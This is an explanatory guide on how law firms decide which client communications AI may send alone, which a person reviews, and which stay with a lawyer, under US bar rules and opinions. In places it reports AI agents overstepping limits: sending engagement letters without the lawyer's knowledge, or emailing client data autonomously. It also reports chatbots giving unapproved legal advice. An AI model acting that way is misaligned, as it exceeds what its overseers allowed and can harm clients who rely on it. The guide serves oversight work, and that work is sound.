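# Human oversight of AI in client-facing legal services: which communications to automate and which to keep with a lawyer

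## Client communications, AI tools and the lawyer's duties

Human oversight of AI in client-facing legal services means deciding which messages an AI system may send to clients on its own and routing the rest through a responsible person. Law firms and legal aid organisations now use AI to answer enquiries, take down facts, report progress and draft advice. Most of the professional rules that govern this work predate the technology, and they hold the lawyer responsible for what reaches the client, whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

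Client messages can have one of three levels of oversight. An automated message goes to the client without a person approving it first. A reviewed message is an AI draft that a responsible person approves before it goes out. A lawyer decides the substance of a lawyer-only message and delivers it personally, even if AI helped prepare it.

### One matter, from enquiry to closing letter

A van turns across a bicycle lane and hits a cyclist, breaking her wrist. That evening she types a question into a law firm's website. She is now a prospective client, meaning someone who consults a lawyer about possibly hiring them. The lawyer owes her some duties even if the firm never takes her on. If it does, she and the firm will exchange messages for a year or more.

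| Stage | What the firm sends |
|---|---|
| First enquiry | An acknowledgement; answers about opening hours, fees and the kinds of case the firm takes |
| Intake | Questions about the accident and the injury; a request for the names of everyone involved, so that the firm can check for conflicts of interest; an appointment |
| Taking or declining the case | An engagement letter with the scope of the work and the fee, or a letter declining the case and warning her that a deadline is running |
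| Gathering evidence | Requests for medical records and pay slips; reminders; receipts |
| Waiting | News that the insurer has the claim, has not replied, or wants another medical examination |
| Questions along the way | Replies on whether she may repair the bicycle, return to work or speak to the insurer |
| Decision | The insurer's offer, the lawyer's estimate of what a court might award, and a recommendation |
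| Setbacks | News that a witness has changed their account, or that a court has dismissed part of the claim |
| Closing | A final account with the deductions from her settlement; a letter that ends the representation and explains what happens to the file |

Several of these messages contain no law. An appointment reminder, for example, needs only the correct date and place. Others contain legal information, which is general statements about law or procedure that are not applied to a particular person's facts. Still others contain legal advice, which applies the law to a particular person's facts or recommends what that person should do.

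The difference between information and advice is simple to state, but an exchange can easily move from one to the other. Suppose the cyclist asks how long she has to sue, and the firm's website replies that injured people in the state have two years. That may be accurate as general information, but the van belonged to the city, and many states require notice of a claim against a public body within months. The reply has misled her because she took it as an answer about her own case. An administrative exchange can also become a request for advice, as when a client responds to a reminder about Thursday's medical examination by asking, "Should I mention my old wrist injury?"

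### What AI can do without a person

In the simplest arrangement, AI drafts for a lawyer. Someone at the firm gives a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) the file notes and asks for a letter about the medical examination. The model composes text from patterns in the data it was trained on, and the letter reads fluently whether or not it is true. A person still has to send it, so a mistake reaches the cyclist only if that person misses it. Such drafting is common. *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (Law360, 2026) listed correspondence among lawyers' four leading uses of AI, alongside research, document creation and document summary.

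A chatbot is software that converses with people by text or voice, without a person at the firm taking part. There are two kinds. For a scripted chatbot, the firm writes every question and reply in advance, so a lawyer can read the whole script before any visitor sees it. A chatbot built on a language model composes each reply during the conversation, so nobody can check the actual replies beforehand, though the firm can restrict its topics and test it on sample questions. Either kind can greet the cyclist at eleven at night, collect her account of the accident and store it, and everything it sends her is an automated message.

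An AI agent can work out the steps towards a goal that a person sets and take them itself, including steps outside the conversation such as sending an email, booking a meeting or opening a file in the firm's records. The State Bar of California, in its *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists client intake among the tasks that agents can carry out autonomously. The Oregon State Bar, in *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026), warned that an agent might send a prospective client an engagement letter without the lawyer's knowledge. This would be a more serious mistake than a poor answer in a chat window, because the cyclist could reasonably believe that she has a lawyer and stop looking for one, while nobody at the firm knows that she exists.

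Firms can limit these risks with a handover, in which the AI system passes the conversation to a person. Whether the handover happens in time depends on how the firm has set up the system, and the lawyer is responsible for that choice under the duties below.

### The lawyer's duties

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national association of lawyers, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the states have adopted with local changes. The rule numbers below refer to the Model Rules.

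The duty of competence (Rule 1.1) requires the legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the matter. An official comment extends the duty to "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". Someone at the cyclist's firm therefore has to know whether the chatbot works from a script, what happens when a question isn't covered by the script, and where her answers go.

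The duty of communication (Rule 1.4) requires a lawyer to keep the client reasonably informed and respond promptly to reasonable requests for information, and automation helps with both. But the lawyer must also explain matters well enough for the client to make informed decisions. When the insurer makes its offer, the cyclist decides whether to settle (Rule 1.2), and an automated message that gives her the figure within seconds may still leave her unable to judge the offer.

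The duty of confidentiality (Rule 1.6) covers all information relating to the representation and requires reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to it. Rule 1.18 similarly protects prospective clients, so even a firm that turns the cyclist away may not freely use or reveal what she typed. A chatbot often sends her words through a vendor's computers, so confidentiality is a concern from her first message. Privilege, which protects confidential lawyer-client communications from compelled disclosure, is a separate protection with its own conditions.

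Partners and managers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm's lawyers follow the rules (Rule 5.1) and that the conduct of non-lawyers who help them is compatible with the lawyers' own obligations (Rule 5.3). Bar committees now apply Rule 5.3 to AI tools and the companies that sell them, but how much checking it requires is less settled. In a plain-language handout, the Oklahoma Bar Association (2025) advised supervisors to review all AI-assisted work before it reaches clients or courts, but also accepted that website chatbots can help firms communicate with the public. Taken literally, the advice to review all work would prevent a firm from letting a chatbot answer existing clients, because nobody reviews a live reply before the client reads it.

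Rule 7.1 forbids false or misleading statements about a lawyer or the lawyer's services, and Rule 7.3 restricts the direct solicitation of clients. If the chatbot's reply to the cyclist includes the claim that people in her position always win, the lawyer has the same problem under Rule 7.1 as if the claim had appeared in a billboard advertisement.

Finally, Rule 5.5 forbids the unauthorised practice of law and forbids lawyers to assist in it. The rule is usually applied to unlicensed people, and it is awkward to apply to software because a chatbot is not a person and a licensed lawyer has put it on the website. The Alabama State Bar has nonetheless addressed chatbots in guidance reported by the National Law Review. Its example is a chatbot that gives prospective clients specific legal advice without disclosing that it is not a lawyer and without a lawyer reviewing its responses. The bar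 says this may be unauthorised practice, and the lawyer who deployed the chatbot may be responsible. Because the example combines two failings, the guidance leaves open what would follow if the firm labelled the chatbot clearly but no lawyer reviewed its responses.

The law in England and Wales differs sharply on this last duty. Parliament has reserved only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people, so anyone may give general legal advice. Giving advice through a chatbot is not in itself an offence, but a solicitors' firm still owes its clients competence, confidentiality and clear information under its regulator's rules.

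### Binding rules and advisory opinions

The ABA's Model Rules are not binding until a state adopts them, and in most states the highest court does this. The court, or an agency under it, also handles discipline. In Illinois, the Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission (ARDC) investigates grievances, and the state's Supreme Court imposed 63 sanctions in 2025, according to the ARDC's *2025 Annual Report Highlights*. The Solicitors Regulation Authority makes the binding rules for solicitors in England and Wales. In the European Union, national bars and legislatures regulate lawyers, and EU legislation on data and AI also applies.

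An ethics opinion is a bar body's published reading of the professional rules. It is usually advisory, so a disciplinary body charges a lawyer with breaking a rule rather than with ignoring an opinion. Opinions still matter in practice because lawyers can point to one they followed and have to explain why they disregarded one. Internet For Lawyers, in *Ethics Opinions Covering Lawyers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), lists opinions, reports and guides from sixteen states and the District of Columbia, but does not say the list is complete. Most come from bar associations, and a few come from courts or their agencies, such as the New Jersey courts' notice of preliminary guidelines.

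Advisory guidance can gain more formal status. In August 2025 the California Supreme Court (2025) directed the State Bar to consider adding the principles of its 2023 AI guidance, and anything further needed to address AI agents, to the comments to the state's conduct rules. The bar's ethics committee drafted changes, which the State Bar of California published as *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence*. Despite that title, the drafts revise only the comments and leave the text of the rules unchanged, as Dent (2026) pointed out in *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice*. In California, comments guide the interpretation of the rules but cannot by themselves support discipline. According to the State Bar of California's *Ethics & Technology Resources*, the bar's trustees approved the separate advisory guidance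 on 14 May 2026, but the proposed amendments were still under consideration in June.

American lawyers commonly start with ABA Formal Opinion 512, which the ABA's ethics committee issued in July 2024. It is advisory everywhere. LawSites, a legal technology news site, called it the association's first major pronouncement on generative AI, but found that earlier state opinions had already covered most of it. The committee wrote that lawyers must reasonably understand the capabilities and limits of the particular tool they use and keep that understanding up to date. They need not become experts, and may draw on other people's expertise.

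The committee said that a lawyer should not rely on AI output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review", which depends on the tool and the task. A tool designed for legal work, or one used only to generate ideas, may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has used it before and has reason to trust its results. Managers should set clear policies, train staff, monitor compliance and make sure that outside vendors protect confidentiality. The committee also said that whether a lawyer must tell the client about the AI depends on the facts of each case.

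The word "verification" is hard to apply to automated client communications. The committee's examples, such as generating ideas or drafting a pleading, assume that a lawyer reads the output and then decides what to do with it, but an automated message reaches the client without that step. The firm can test the system beforehand and read the transcript afterwards, but Opinion 512 largely leaves the question of whether either counts as an appropriate degree of review to later guidance, which the committee expected. Florida's bar had already addressed website chatbots in January 2024. Since then, Oregon and Alabama have addressed chatbots at more length, and Oregon and California have addressed agents.

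### Why firms automate

Clients often complain that their lawyers don't keep them informed. In England and Wales, the Legal Ombudsman, which resolves complaints about lawyers' service, received 14,259 new complaints in the year to March 2026, 37% more than the year before. In its *2025/26 annual complaints data and insight*, poor communication accounts for 24% of the complaint types that clients selected, delay or failure to progress for 22%, and failure to advise for 19%. Among upheld complaints, the shares are 25% for communication, 19% for delay and 9% for failure to advise. The two sets of complaints are not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that clients who complain of poor communication are often right.

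American figures support the same conclusion, but less precisely. The ARDC received 5,586 grievances in 2025, and 45% alleged neglect, incompetence or poor communication. Illinois counts the three together, so the share for communication alone is unknown. The next category, fee disputes, made up 8%. The Ohio Board of Professional Conduct's *Disciplinary Case Statistics 2023-2025* lists neglect or failure to protect the client's interest as the most common disciplinary offence of 2025, at 20%.

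These numbers support automatic updates for part of the problem, though none of them measures whether automation reduces complaints. The Legal Ombudsman reports that clients were unclear about what was happening, which a timely message can fix, but also about why the lawyer had made a decision or what a charge was for, which a status update will not explain. On personal injury cases like the cyclist's, the Ombudsman noted that online portals can be a good way to keep clients up to date, provided that clients understand from the outset how much communication they will get and by what route.

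Use of AI in the legal profession has grown quickly. In the ABA's national survey, the share of respondents using it rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, according to LawSites' *ABA tech survey finds growing adoption of AI in legal practice* (2025). The State Bar of Texas's *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports a rise from 30% to 62% in two years. The figure is higher among larger and more technically minded firms. Ambrogi's *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?* (2026) reports that 94% of over 500 members of the International Legal Technology Association were using or exploring generative AI. LexisNexis, which sells legal AI, also put adoption at 94% among 543 legal professionals in the United Kingdom in *Scaling up*.

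These percentages are poor evidence of how many firms let AI talk to clients. Legal research was the most common use in Texas, at 53%. In the technology association's survey, the leading uses were writing first drafts, taking meeting notes, research and summarising long documents, each reported by between 73% and 79% of firms. Client intake was not among them, and a reliable figure from a bar or regulator for AI use in intake is hard to find. The cyclist's lawyer very probably uses AI, but it is much less certain that AI will answer her first question.

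Many firms have no internal rules on AI. In autumn 2025, the software company 8am surveyed more than 1,300 legal professionals. *By The Numbers* (North Carolina Bar Association, 2026) reports that 43% said their firm had no formal AI policy and no plans to write one, and only 9% said their firm had a written policy and enforced it. More than half (54%) said their firm had no training on responsible use and planned none, although policies and training are among the first measures Opinion 512 calls for from a firm's managers.

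## Deciding which messages to automate

A firm that writes an AI policy has to decide which kinds of message should be automated, reviewed or lawyer-only. The six questions below are a working method. No bar prescribes it, but the professional rules largely determine the answers to the questions about advice, client decisions and confidentiality. Every message starts as automated. An answer can move it up to reviewed or lawyer-only, and no later answer moves it back down.

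1. Does the message apply the law to this person's facts? If so, a lawyer must at least review it.
2. Does the client have to make a decision that affects their legal rights? If so, it is lawyer-only.
3. How bad would an error be, and could anyone reverse it in time? If it could do lasting harm, a person must review the message.
4. Would the client notice the error? If not, a person must review the message unless the harm would be trivial.
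5. Is the client distressed, or is the news likely to distress them? If so, it is lawyer-only.
6. Does the message send confidential information to anyone outside the firm other than the client? If so, a person must review it.

A firm can sort its reminders, receipts and standard letters in advance, but an AI system has to classify each client question before replying. If it misclassifies a request for advice as a scheduling question, the client gets an automated answer to a legal problem. It is safer to give the system a short list of questions it may answer and have it pass everything else to a person.

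### Legal information and legal advice

The Minnesota State Bar Association's *A profession at the crossroads* (2024) points out that until recently only people could apply the law to specific facts. A leaflet or web page could state the law, but somebody had to work out what it meant for a particular tenant. Given the statute and the tenant's story, a language model can produce an answer much like a lawyer's, so a firm can no longer assume that everything its software sends is information rather than legal advice.

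Suppose a landlord has sued to evict a tenant for unpaid rent. Telling her "A tenant who doesn't respond to an eviction claim can lose by default" is giving information, but telling her "Your landlord served you on Monday, so you must respond by Friday" is giving advice. The second message is short and recommends no strategy, but it is advice because the sender has applied the deadline rule to her dates.

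In workshops reported in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024), legal experts suggested that an AI system meant to give legal information rather than advice should not judge the legal consequences of a specific case, recommend actions, predict results or weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a course of action. The researchers related these limits to the four steps that law students learn for analysing a problem: identify the issue, state the rule, apply the rule to the facts, and conclude. The first two steps generally produce information, and the last two can produce advice.

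The tests help with most messages, but the boundary has never been exact. Cheong and colleagues cite a 1966 case in which a court treated the publication of a booklet on trusts and tax as unauthorised legal advice, although a booklet cannot address any particular reader's facts. A client's question can also be less routine than it sounds. The American Bar Association's ethics committee, in its advisory Formal Opinion 506, *Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistants* (2023), separates questions about a firm's procedures, such as how to pay a bill, from questions that require applying law to facts. It warns that a client who asks how long the lawyer will spend on a matter may be asking about the case itself, which is a question only the lawyer can answer.

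2Civility, the website of a commission on professionalism in Illinois, advises that a firm's chatbot should answer only factual questions and should not interpret the law or recommend what to do. This advice is easy to follow with a scripted chatbot but harder with a language model, partly because users want more than facts. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025), a study of questions people asked a language model about legal problems, found only 117 queries, about 3%, in which the user treated the model as a sophisticated search engine. In many of the others, users supplied facts and expected an opinion.

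### What legal experts would let AI answer

Cheong and colleagues held seven online workshops in August 2023 with 20 lawyers, law teachers, law students and researchers, nearly all in the United States. The team collected 33 realistic questions from an online legal advice forum and from legal practice, on areas such as housing, employment, family and criminal law. Each expert picked two to four questions and chose how a general-purpose chatbot should respond. The seven options ranged from giving a content warning or refusing to answer, to supplying relevant law and helping the person think the question through, to recommending specific actions.

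Nobody chose the content warning, and few chose recommending actions. Most votes fell in between, on responses that inform the person without telling them what to do. From the discussions the researchers drew 25 dimensions for judging an AI answer, in four groups:

- The user: where they live, how much law they know, whether their account is reliable, and whether they can act on the answer.
- The question: which facts are missing, which laws apply, how much is at stake, and what kind of answer the person wants.
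- The AI system: its accuracy, its grasp of context, its confidentiality, its biases, and who is accountable for its mistakes.
- The effects: what the answer could do to the user and to other people.

The experts had public chatbots such as ChatGPT in mind, and some of their objections are weaker when a law firm runs the system. They worried that nobody is accountable for a public chatbot's bad advice and that its conversations are not privileged. A firm's lawyer is accountable, and owes confidentiality even to a prospective client. But their concern about missing facts applies fully to firms, because a firm's chatbot also receives only the tenant's side, and only what she thinks is worth mentioning. One expert's point about agency also applies fully. People can often act on legal advice at once, for example by sacking an employee or filing a complaint, whereas patients usually need a professional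 to carry out a treatment.

The study was small, and the experts disagreed on how far AI should go. Those who used AI more were more open to detailed, tailored answers. The experts' complaints about accuracy also concern the models of 2023, and the researchers expected such limitations to change. But a better model would still need to ask for facts. The experts' most widely discussed proposal was that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as a lawyer does at a first meeting. The legal and mental-health experts who drafted policies for language models in *PolicyPad* (2025) also agreed that a model should draw out key information before it helps.

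More recent models still often fail to do this. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), four lawyers each read ten chatbot conversations in their own field, and lawyers in every field complained that the chatbots had not asked for necessary facts. For example, some chatbots didn't ask about neurological injuries in a car accident case, although accident victims tend to mention only broken bones or whatever seems most serious to them. When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several chatbots, including leading 2026 models, suggested steps such as filing for bankruptcy. The reviewing lawyer would first have asked about the homeowners' finances and whether a delay would help.

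The same researchers measured how readily chatbots go beyond legal information and give advice. They turned 65 court decisions on unauthorised practice into test conversations, each with a personal story and three requests for the kind of help that the court had reserved for lawyers. They ran the conversations on 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. By their classification, 58.4% of the 26,910 responses contained advice. The rate for individual models ranged from 20.3% to 88.5%, and newer models gave advice more often. These percentages don't show how often ordinary users receive advice, because the researchers wrote the requests to elicit it. The labels are also approximate, because a language model assigned them and it agreed with the two human labellers less closely than they agreed with each other.

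Escher and colleagues tested 23 models without a law firm's instructions, so a firm's own well-configured chatbot might do much better. Their results still show which problems a firm's instructions need to correct. Of the 23 models, 21 gave advice more often when the user mentioned where they lived, which a firm will normally ask. Recommendations to see a lawyer or legal aid organisation also became less common after the first reply, with a median fall of 12.6 percentage points. A firm that tests its chatbot only with single questions could miss this fall, so it should test whole conversations.

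### Can a law firm's own chatbot practise law without a licence?

The earlier example of a website chatbot that gives specific advice without a label or a lawyer's review comes from the Alabama State Bar's advisory document *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026). The document bases the lawyer's possible responsibility on Rules 5.5, 5.3 and 8.4 (misconduct).

In its list of main concerns, the bar also says that lawyers cannot let AI tools give legal advice directly to clients without a lawyer's supervision. It makes no exception for chatbots that identify themselves as software, so a clear label may prevent deception but doesn't remove the need for supervision.

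The argument that such a chatbot engages in unauthorised practice is that only a licensed lawyer may apply the law to another person's facts. On this view, a chatbot that tells the tenant she has a good defence is giving legal advice without a licence, and the lawyer who installed it is assisting. Escher and colleagues support a version of this view, writing that the doctrine, with some exceptions, depends on the function performed, whether by a person, a book or a chatbot. In 1999 a federal court in Texas found that a program for preparing wills and similar documents had practised law, and the state's legislature responded by exempting software that carries a disclaimer.

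One objection to calling a firm's chatbot unauthorised practice is that a licensed lawyer is responsible for it. The ban on unauthorised practice protects people from advisers who have no duty of competence or confidentiality, face no professional discipline and are generally not liable for malpractice. The firm's client has these protections. If the chatbot is merely a tool, the lawyer is practising law with it, as with a form letter, and any complaint should be about how competently the lawyer used it.

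An insurer sued OpenAI after a woman used ChatGPT to try to undo a settlement, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Lawsuit Alleges AI Chatbot Engages in Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026). The insurer's claims include unlicensed practice of law. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, making the related argument that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person. A ruling may not settle the matter for law firms, since no licensed lawyer was responsible for ChatGPT's answers.

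However, this objection would also let a firm's receptionist give legal opinions, because a licensed lawyer is responsible for her work too. The American Bar Association's Opinion 506 allows trained non-lawyers to take down facts, run a first check for conflicts and answer general questions about fees, but not to apply the law to a prospective client's facts. When a question calls for that, they can take it to the lawyer and pass on the lawyer's answer if it is simple enough. The receptionist can therefore lawfully pass on an answer that a lawyer decided, but her job at a law firm doesn't authorise her to give legal opinions of her own.

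Alabama's bar applies the same reasoning to software, treating AI as a non-lawyer assistant. On this view, the outcome depends on how much a lawyer contributed to the advice. If a lawyer reviews and approves the draft for the tenant, the advice is the lawyer's. A scripted chatbot is less clear, because a lawyer has decided in advance what tenants with certain facts should hear, but nobody has checked that the script fits this tenant. If a language model composes advice and sends it immediately, no lawyer has considered her case. It is unsettled whether testing and later checks amount to supervision. Alabama's example refers to a lawyer's review of the responses, which suggests that more than testing is needed, but the bar says only that such a chatbot "may" engage in unauthorised practice.

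The better view is that a firm's chatbot doesn't break Rule 5.5 merely because it is software, but that the lawyer runs a real risk of breaking the rule when the chatbot gives advice no lawyer has approved. A lawyer who defeated a Rule 5.5 complaint could still face one about competence or supervision over the same message. In England and Wales, anyone may give general legal advice, so competence and supervision are the main concerns.

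In a February 2026 ethics opinion, Oregon's bar answered "Yes, qualified" when asked whether lawyers may use AI agents that deal autonomously with prospective clients, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026). The two bars' positions are compatible if the agent collects facts and books appointments and a lawyer gives the advice.

### Decisions, errors and distress

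Most client choices are harmless to automate. A client can choose between a Thursday and a Friday appointment without help. But a lawyer should handle choices that use or give up a legal right, because Rule 1.4 requires the lawyer to explain enough for the client to decide. The clearest example is whether to accept a settlement. In Opinion 506, an American Bar Association committee says a lawyer must also respond when a prospective client asks which legal services to buy, wants to negotiate the fee, or asks what the engagement agreement obliges them to do.

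The Florida Bar's proposed advisory opinion says that AI agents should never negotiate claims, take depositions or engage in activities that call for a lawyer's own judgment, as Robert (2026) reported in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*. This limit would clearly cover an agent that answered the landlord's offer with a counter-offer.

The severity of an error matters even when a message contains no legal advice. If an automated message gives the tenant the wrong time for an office appointment, she wastes a trip and the firm has to rebook, but if it gives her the wrong date for the hearing, she may miss it and lose her home. The two messages look almost identical, and the same software may take both details from the same calendar. Some mistakes may even be irreversible, and Escher and colleagues give the example of a missed deadline in deportation proceedings.

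Clients can catch errors in only some kinds of message. The tenant knows how many photographs she sent, so she can correct a receipt that lists the wrong number, but she can't tell whether the firm has misstated a filing deadline. Citing earlier research, Escher and colleagues report that people without legal training struggle to verify what chatbots tell them, and often don't check or ask another chatbot. Even when a client could catch a serious error, she may do so too late, so a person should still review messages where an error would be serious. But reviewers miss some errors and their time costs money, so it makes little sense to have them approve every receipt.

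The person who reviews a message must be able to recognise its likely errors. A paralegal can check a hearing date against the court's notice, but the Alabama State Bar warns that staff may lack the training to spot misstatements of law. It advises firms never to let non-lawyers submit AI-generated work without a lawyer's review.

Distress is harder to predict. A firm knows that an eviction order will upset the tenant, but it may not know that she opened a routine request for pay slips an hour after losing her job. One of Cheong's participants wanted AI systems to offer users empathy and acknowledgement, but thought it highly problematic for a system to influence people's emotions without oversight. A sympathetic automated sentence may do no harm, but a frightened client may misread even an accurate message, and a lawyer talking to her can notice and explain again. The system therefore needs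 a way to hand the conversation to a person when a client shows distress partway through.

### California's limits on AI agents

The State Bar of California's 2026 guidance deals with agents in more detail than most. It is advisory. The bar tells lawyers not to deploy agents in a way that lets them do any of the following without "meaningful lawyer supervision and review":

- make substantive legal determinations, for example that the landlord's notice to the tenant was invalid;
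- communicate legal advice, for example by telling her so;
- prepare and file pleadings, such as her formal response to the landlord's claim;
- otherwise act in a representative capacity, for example by dealing with the landlord's lawyer on her behalf.

The bar doesn't define "meaningful", but it asks for both supervision and review. A firm that only samples an agent's advice after clients have received it would struggle to claim it had done both. The committee that wrote the guidance also notes in a footnote that the duty of competence itself requires a lawyer to supervise technological agents. This avoids part of the debate about unauthorised practice and means that a California lawyer can't escape the obligation by arguing that Rule 5.3 covers only human assistants.

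The passage on confidentiality goes further and prohibits lawyers from deploying an agent in a way that permits "autonomous external transmission of client information" without appropriate safeguards and human review. The prohibition expressly covers automated communications, filings and data transfers. For example, an agent clearly shouldn't email the tenant's bank statements to the landlord's lawyer on its own, because it might attach the wrong file or include more than the lawyer intended.

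It is less clear whether the passage covers messages to the client. Read literally, it does, because the tenant is outside the firm and a reminder of her hearing contains information about her case. A person would then have to review every such reminder that an agent sends. The passage could also be read more narrowly, as meant to prevent disclosure to the wrong people, in which case it would not cover sending a client her own information. The heading supports the narrower reading because it concerns the duty of confidentiality, while the express mention of automated communications supports the literal one. The bar also says elsewhere that lawyers remain responsible for reviewing and approving all outputs.

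A cautious California firm can follow the literal reading with little extra work. A paralegal can approve the week's hearing reminders as a single list, or the agent can send a notice with no details, such as "You have a new message", and keep the rest behind a login. An ordinary calendar program that sends a fixed reminder is probably not an agent, because it doesn't plan or choose its own steps.

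One comment the bar has proposed adding to California's rules would require lawyers to verify the legal authorities they cite to clients as well as to courts, so a chatbot that quotes statutes to the tenant would need checking too. The public can respond to the proposals until 12 January 2027, according to the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page. Any rule change would also need the state Supreme Court's approval, according to Mohebbi and Brewer's (2026) report to the bar's trustees, *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*. The legislature has separately considered a bill that explicitly regulates lawyers' use of generative AI (Carolino, 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*), and a statute, unlike the guidance, would bind lawyers.

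The Alabama State Bar gives similar but more procedural advice on agents. It recommends a documented human review before an agent acts on a client's matter, and a written list of the tasks that the agent may and may not perform autonomously. These recommendations conflict if read strictly, because an agent that needs approval before every action has no autonomous tasks. A sensible way to reconcile them is for a lawyer to approve low-risk tasks as a class, in writing, and for a person to approve everything else individually.

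### An eviction defence, message by message

Suppose a legal aid organisation represents the tenant and her hearing is on Tuesday. The table sorts twelve messages from her case. Entries in quotation marks are her questions, and for these the class applies to the reply.

| Message | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment at the office on Thursday at 2 pm | Automated | It contains no law, and staff can rebook if the time is wrong |
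| Receipt for her photographs of the damp bedroom | Automated | She knows what she sent and can correct a mistake |
| Standard list of documents to bring | Automated | A lawyer wrote it for all tenants, and staff can ask for missing items later |
| "What happens at an eviction hearing?" | Automated | The reply is general information in words that a lawyer has approved |
| First notice of the hearing's date, time and courtroom | Reviewed | A wrong date could cost her the case, and she might not notice it |
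| "Do I have to attend on Tuesday?" | Reviewed | The answer depends on her hearing, the court's rules and the evidence she can give |
| "Do I qualify for the county's rent assistance?" | Reviewed | The reply applies the scheme's conditions to her income and debts |
| Request to the landlord's lawyer for the rent records | Reviewed | It discloses information about her case and acts on her behalf |
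| "Can I stop paying rent until the heating works?" | Lawyer-only | She must decide whether to use a legal right, and a mistake could strengthen the landlord's case |
| The landlord's offer to cancel her debt if she leaves by 30 June | Lawyer-only | Only she can accept it, and she needs advice first |
| News that the court has ordered her eviction | Lawyer-only | It is distressing, and she may have little time to appeal |
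| A midnight message that she "can't go on" | Lawyer-only | She is in distress, and an automated reply could make matters worse |

When a tenant asks, "Do I have to attend on Tuesday?", a lawyer should approve the answer because it requires applying the law to her facts. In some cases the lawyer can appear alone, but in others the tenant's evidence is her whole defence, or the court will decide against her if she is absent. A chatbot with access to the calendar could easily treat the question as one about scheduling. Once a lawyer has approved the answer, a paralegal or the AI system can pass it on.

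But she may have asked on Monday night, when no lawyer is available. If the system wrongly tells her to attend, she loses a morning and perhaps some wages, but if it wrongly tells her to stay home, she may lose the case. A lawyer can therefore approve one holding reply in advance for all eviction clients: "Plan to attend unless your lawyer tells you otherwise." The system can send it immediately and put her question at the top of the lawyer's list for the morning.

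A message's class can change once somebody has checked the facts in it, as with the hearing notice. After a paralegal has checked the date against the court's notice, the system can automatically repeat the message the week before and the day before the hearing. If the court moves the hearing, somebody needs to check the new date.

Some harmless questions suggest a problem. If the tenant asks, "What is a default judgment?", the system can send the approved definition, a decision against someone who failed to respond or appear, because that is legal information. But people rarely ask this out of curiosity, and she may have just opened a letter saying that the court has entered one against her. The system should also ask whether she has received something from the court and alert a lawyer if she has.

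The midnight message is the hardest to fit into the three classes. The table marks it lawyer-only because no AI system should handle it alone, but at that hour a trained person on call is more useful to the client than a lawyer who won't read the message until nine. An automated reply with emergency numbers is worth sending immediately, provided the system also alerts the person on call.

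## Automated intake of prospective clients

The tenant in the last example was already a client, so her lawyers knew who she was and what her case was about. When someone first contacts a firm, the firm knows neither, and that person may not know which facts matter or how long they have to act. A mistake at this stage can also force the firm to give up existing clients, because it has duties even to people it never takes on.

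Two advisory opinions deal with intake chatbots directly. The Florida Bar's *Opinion 24-1* (2024) covers generative AI in general and gives intake a few paragraphs. The Oregon State Bar's Formal Opinion 2026-208 is entirely about chatbots and AI agents, and cites Florida's opinion several times. Neither bar sets out a full sequence for intake, but their advice and the binding conduct rules fit together like this:

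| Step | Main rule or advice behind it |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the system as AI | Rule 7.1 on misleading statements; Florida's opinion |
| 2. Ask whether the person already has a lawyer | Rule 4.2 on contact with represented people; Florida's opinion |
| 3. Take the names needed for a conflict check | Rule 1.18 on prospective clients |
| 4. Ask about urgent deadlines | Rules 1.1 (competence) and 1.3 (diligence) |
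| 5. Gather the facts | Rules 5.3 and 5.5; Florida's limits on non-lawyers |
| 6. Notify a responsible lawyer | Rules 1.18 and 5.3; Oregon's opinion |
| 7. Interview the person | Oregon's Rule 7.3(a) on solicitation |
| 8. Accept or decline in writing | Rule 1.5 on fees; Oregon's advice to tell people where they stand |

### Names before the story

The first message the injured cyclist sees in the firm's chat window should identify the system as AI. Florida's bar says that lawyers "must" tell prospective clients that the replies come from software and not from anyone at the firm. The earlier draft, which Florida Bar News published as *Proposed Advisory Opinion 24-1*, used "should". A firm can defeat the purpose of this disclosure by putting it at the foot of the page and giving the chatbot a first name and a photograph ("Hi, I'm Emma from the intake team"). Oregon's bar notes that other bars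 consider an unidentified chatbot potentially misleading under Rule 7.1, and separate disclosure laws may also apply.

Florida's bar suggests that lawyers consider having the chatbot ask whether a visitor already has a lawyer, and limit the conversation if so. Rule 4.2 generally forbids a lawyer acting for one side to discuss the matter with a person the lawyer knows to be represented in it, unless that person's lawyer agrees. If the firm had already taken the cyclist's case and the van's driver told the chatbot he had a lawyer, the chatbot would have to stop. But the same answer from the cyclist might only mean that she wants a second opinion, which a firm with no client in the matter is free to give. The chatbot should pass her to a person, because closing the conversation whenever someone answers yes would turn her away for no reason.

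The order of the next questions matters because of what Oregon's bar calls disqualifying information. Under the Model Rules, this is information that could significantly harm the prospective client in the matter. A lawyer who receives it may not act for someone with materially adverse interests in the same or a substantially related matter, subject to limited exceptions. Suppose the driver has no lawyer and types, "I was looking at my phone when I turned." The firm may now have to stop acting for the cyclist, even though it never wanted the driver as a client. Oregon's bar applies the rule to information received through a chatbot, so it can apply even if no lawyer took part in the conversation.

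A chatbot that opens with "Tell us what happened" risks this problem. A safer one first asks for the kind of event and the names of the people and organisations involved, and requests the story only after the conflict check. Software can do much of the checking. According to Citizen Portal's account of a panel discussion, a legal aid programme in Virginia automatically checks intake records for conflicts, and paralegals can repeat or confirm the check when a match is ambiguous. The automatic check can still miss a conflict if the cyclist writes "a parks van" and the firm's records list the city.

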